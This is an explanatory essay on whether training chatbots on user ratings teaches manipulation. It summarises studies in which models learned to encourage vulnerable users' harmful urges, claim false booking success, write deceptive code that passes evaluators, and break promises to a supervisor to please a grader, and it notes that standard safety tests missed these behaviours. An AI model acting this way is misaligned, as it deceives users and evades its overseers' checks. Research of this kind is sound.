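Watching what people do has a different weakness, because a saver who buys the fund may trust the assistant or may have liked the fund already. A researcher can separate the two explanations by changing the source of a claim. After a month of conversations, half the savers read a new claim about mortgages from the assistant, and the other half read the same claim on an unfamiliar website. Random assignment makes the two groups' earlier beliefs about mortgages similar on average. If the claim moves the first group by 24 points and the second by 9, the extra 15 points come from trust in the assistant. The savers should also stand to lose something if their choice goes wrong, since trust in Jacovi and colleagues' sense requires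 risk.

To find out whether the trust is warranted, the researcher has to vary the assistant's reliability as well as its warmth. People could use one of four versions for a few weeks, on questions where they sometimes learn the right answer. The share who then follow its advice might look like this:

| | Right 90% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain assistant** | 60% | 35% |
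| **Warm assistant** | 80% | 75% |

In this invented case, people who use the plain assistant notice when its advice is unreliable and rely on it 25 percentage points less. People who use the warm assistant rely on it only 5 points less. Warmth adds 20 points of reliance when the advice is good and 40 when it is bad, so it increases reliance most when relying on the assistant is harmful.

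## Whether training on user feedback produces manipulation in language models

A company could unintentionally build a warm but unreliable assistant by training its model on users' ratings, if users rated warmth highly. More generally, work on recommender systems predicts that, with enough training, a system whose reward depends on a person's reactions will learn to change the person. Researchers can test this without first defining manipulation, by training a model on user feedback and examining what it learns.

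### What the prediction requires

The reward has to come from the user, and some released chatbots have been trained partly on such rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta rewarded a chatbot for replies that users were likely to mark with a heart emoji. Both companies combined these signals with other rewards, such as one for safety.

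The system must also be able to influence the user before the reward arrives. A reader usually clicks on an article before reading it, so the article can affect only later clicks, but a chatbot user rates a reply after reading it, so the reply can influence its own rating. Training on single replies therefore leaves an incentive to influence the user, though it removes any gain from influence that takes several turns to raise ratings.

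Finally, training on user feedback can produce manipulation only if the model tries manipulative replies that users rate well. Safety training makes harmful replies rare, so it wasn't obvious that ordinary training methods would find them.

### A test with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the prediction on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They put it in four kinds of conversation:

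| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
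| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening situations, about 128,000 in all, and each conversation lasted one or two turns. Training repeated three steps until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The current model talks to simulated users.
2. Another language model predicts how each user would rate the conversation, and the best and worst conversations get a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
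3. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.

This algorithm can learn from single ratings, which is what ordinary users leave, whereas standard methods need someone to compare two replies.

Without being instructed to influence anyone, the model began producing the harmful replies within a few rounds through random variation in its output, and they became more extreme as training continued. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. Lengthening conversations to as many as ten steps made little difference, but training was unstable at that length, so this result is weak evidence of what better methods would do.

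The four settings support the prediction to different degrees. The users with harmful urges or strong opinions had them before the conversation, so the model could get a high reward by endorsing those urges or opinions without changing them. In the booking setting, the model deceived users, but even a perfect reasoner might have believed it if they couldn't see that the tool had failed.

The advice setting is most like Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories, since the model changed what users did and better ratings followed. But Williams and colleagues built this benefit into the simulation, much as the polarisation effect was built into the news-feed experiment, and they concede that the set-up is unrealistic.

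### The vulnerable 2%

It is also unrealistic to assume that everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The others came across as independent and preferred good advice.

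Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving well with everyone else. Changing only the user's character traits in an otherwise almost identical situation changed the advice, which shows that the model was responding to the description of the user. The result also held when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

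An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose vulnerable users give a thumbs-up to encouragement 90% of the time and to good advice 30% of the time, while for other users the figures are 10% and 80%. With 2% of users vulnerable, the average approval rates are:

- **Good advice for everyone:** 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 30 = 79.0%
- **Encouragement for everyone:** 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 90 = 11.6%
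- **Encouragement for vulnerable users only:** 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 90 = 80.2%

Targeting earns the most, but only by 1.2 percentage points, which a company could easily mistake for a small improvement in quality.

All of these ratings came from language models, which are imperfect substitutes for people. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. That seems enough to show that an incentive could exist, but not how strongly a real chatbot would respond to it. Real users also don't come with a written description of their character, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations may have something similar.

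Some evidence comes from real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how accurately human evaluators judged a model's answers before and after ordinary training on human feedback. On programming tasks, the trained models wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed the evaluators' tests. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for. This behavior fits the bounded-rationality definition of manipulation better than flattery does, because someone with unlimited time would have found the mistakes.

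### Safety training and filters

In one of two attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This didn't reduce the behaviour much, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the bad behaviour, but the model still learned it from borderline conversations that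 got through.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the original training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored about the same as before training, presumably because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful advice. To detect this advice, an auditor would need conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer has.

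A model's written reasoning is only weak evidence of its intent, because it may not reflect how the model actually reaches its answer. When Williams and colleagues let a model reason in private before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and it was often willing to manipulate or deceive people, supposedly for their own benefit.

### Evidence from released chatbots

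On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's behaviour on too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new reward based on user ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it did well on automated tests and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

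This fits the prediction, and it shows that user approval is a poor check on a model that has learned to win it. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

Han and colleagues better isolated the effect of the reward by training three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, then randomly assigning real users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

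| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often at the end of a pleasant conversation. The model learned to sound more cheerful, to ask about half as many follow-up questions, and to say goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

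Rewarding a reaction from real users taught a model to get more of that reaction, partly at the expense of being useful. This isn't yet manipulation, since a needless goodbye hardly exploits anyone's reasoning, and Han and colleagues didn't measure whether users' beliefs or reliance changed. The habit is also the opposite of companion apps' attempts to stop people from leaving, though what a model learns depends on which reaction is rewarded.

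*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes social chatbots that Meta built to increase engagement. Meta trained them mainly on annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. It also selected some training examples by predicting whether the user would write again within ten minutes.

Meta used reinforcement learning to optimize one reply at a time, but compared versions of the model by how much people used them over seven days. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use, and Meta chose one training algorithm over another partly because it did better in such a comparison. A developer's choices can therefore reintroduce a longer horizon, even if the algorithm optimizes only single replies. As with moreish content, heavier use could mean either that people enjoyed the conversations more or that they found them harder to leave.

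### What users reward in real conversations

Training on user ratings would protect users if they gave bad ratings to replies that undermined their judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for signs that the conversations could distort users' beliefs, or that users were handing over their moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It came mostly from the assistant validating what users already believed, and seldom from invented facts.

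The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. But when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values, or made judgments that didn't reflect them, the share was much lower, and these users often expressed regret. Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average, probably because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false.

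Ratings seem to discourage influence that people soon regret, but not influence that they fail to notice. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

Developers don't have to use raw user ratings as the reward. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited problematic answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and selected among them using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger selection barely changed the share of problematic answers, so the preference model didn't noticeably favour them, as users' thumbs-ups appeared to, or penalise them.

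### Learning what the grader wants

Training on user feedback could teach a model a fixed habit, such as saying "bye", or a general ability to infer what earns approval. The difference matters because a model with the general ability could adapt to each new user. The two kinds of model can be hard to tell apart because both score well in training.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents to give them different beliefs about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though breaking the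 promise would help them finish.

The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap between the two conditions therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. As training went on, the model also increasingly made coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, that matched what it believed the grader rewarded.

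This makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue approval in general, but it doesn't show that chatbots pursue their users' approval. The grader was a program, the tasks involved coding, and the evidence of growth over training came from a single run. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model trained on human feedback might be most aware of what earns rewards in conversation, but they didn't test one.

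### Flattery and imitation

Much of this evidence concerns flattery, which isn't always manipulation. Someone who asks for encouragement before a job interview wants a friendly reply, not an impartial estimate of their chances. Flattery can also mislead without exploiting faulty reasoning, as the simulation with ideal Bayesian users showed.

A model can learn flattery or manipulation without a reward, by imitating the compliments, sales pitches and guilt trips in its training text. Williams and colleagues report that agreement with users in their political setting was already high before the feedback training began, and they say it is somewhat unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes most of the earlier evidence as observational.

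Imitation and reward can also work together. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a mathematical result about when training on human comparisons amplifies sycophancy. It depends on whether, among the replies the model already gives, those that endorse the user's view tend to earn more reward. For a small amount of training with a standard method, the change in the share of endorsing replies is roughly

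change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × g

where p is the share at the start, g is the average extra reward for endorsing the user, and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model endorses users' mistaken beliefs in 20% of its replies. With g = 0.5 and β = 1, the share rises by about 8 percentage points. If it started at 1%, it would rise by only about half a point. Imitation supplies the behaviour and the reward multiplies it, although repeated rounds can turn even a rare behaviour into a common one. If endorsing users earned less reward than correcting them, g would be negative and training would reduce sycophancy.

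### Incentives without a human model

These experiments avoid one of the main difficulties in applying the recommender definitions to conversation, which is specifying how a message changes a person's beliefs. Real or simulated users supply the reactions instead. The same model trained without user feedback can serve as the baseline.

A bank could test how savers' ratings affect its assistant by training one version with the ratings in the reward and another without them. If only the first version recommended an expensive fund more often to anxious savers than to confident ones, the ratings would have taught it to treat anxious savers differently. This difference wouldn't show that the savers' beliefs had changed or that the assistant had exploited their anxiety. The ratings might also have taught it to explain fees more patiently to anxious savers, and a test for different treatment alone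 would flag that too.

Finding no difference between the two versions wouldn't show that the assistant doesn't manipulate users, because both might have learned the same sales tactics from human text. Checking the training rewards would also miss a hidden goal that a developer writes into the model's instructions, as Sabour and colleagues did.
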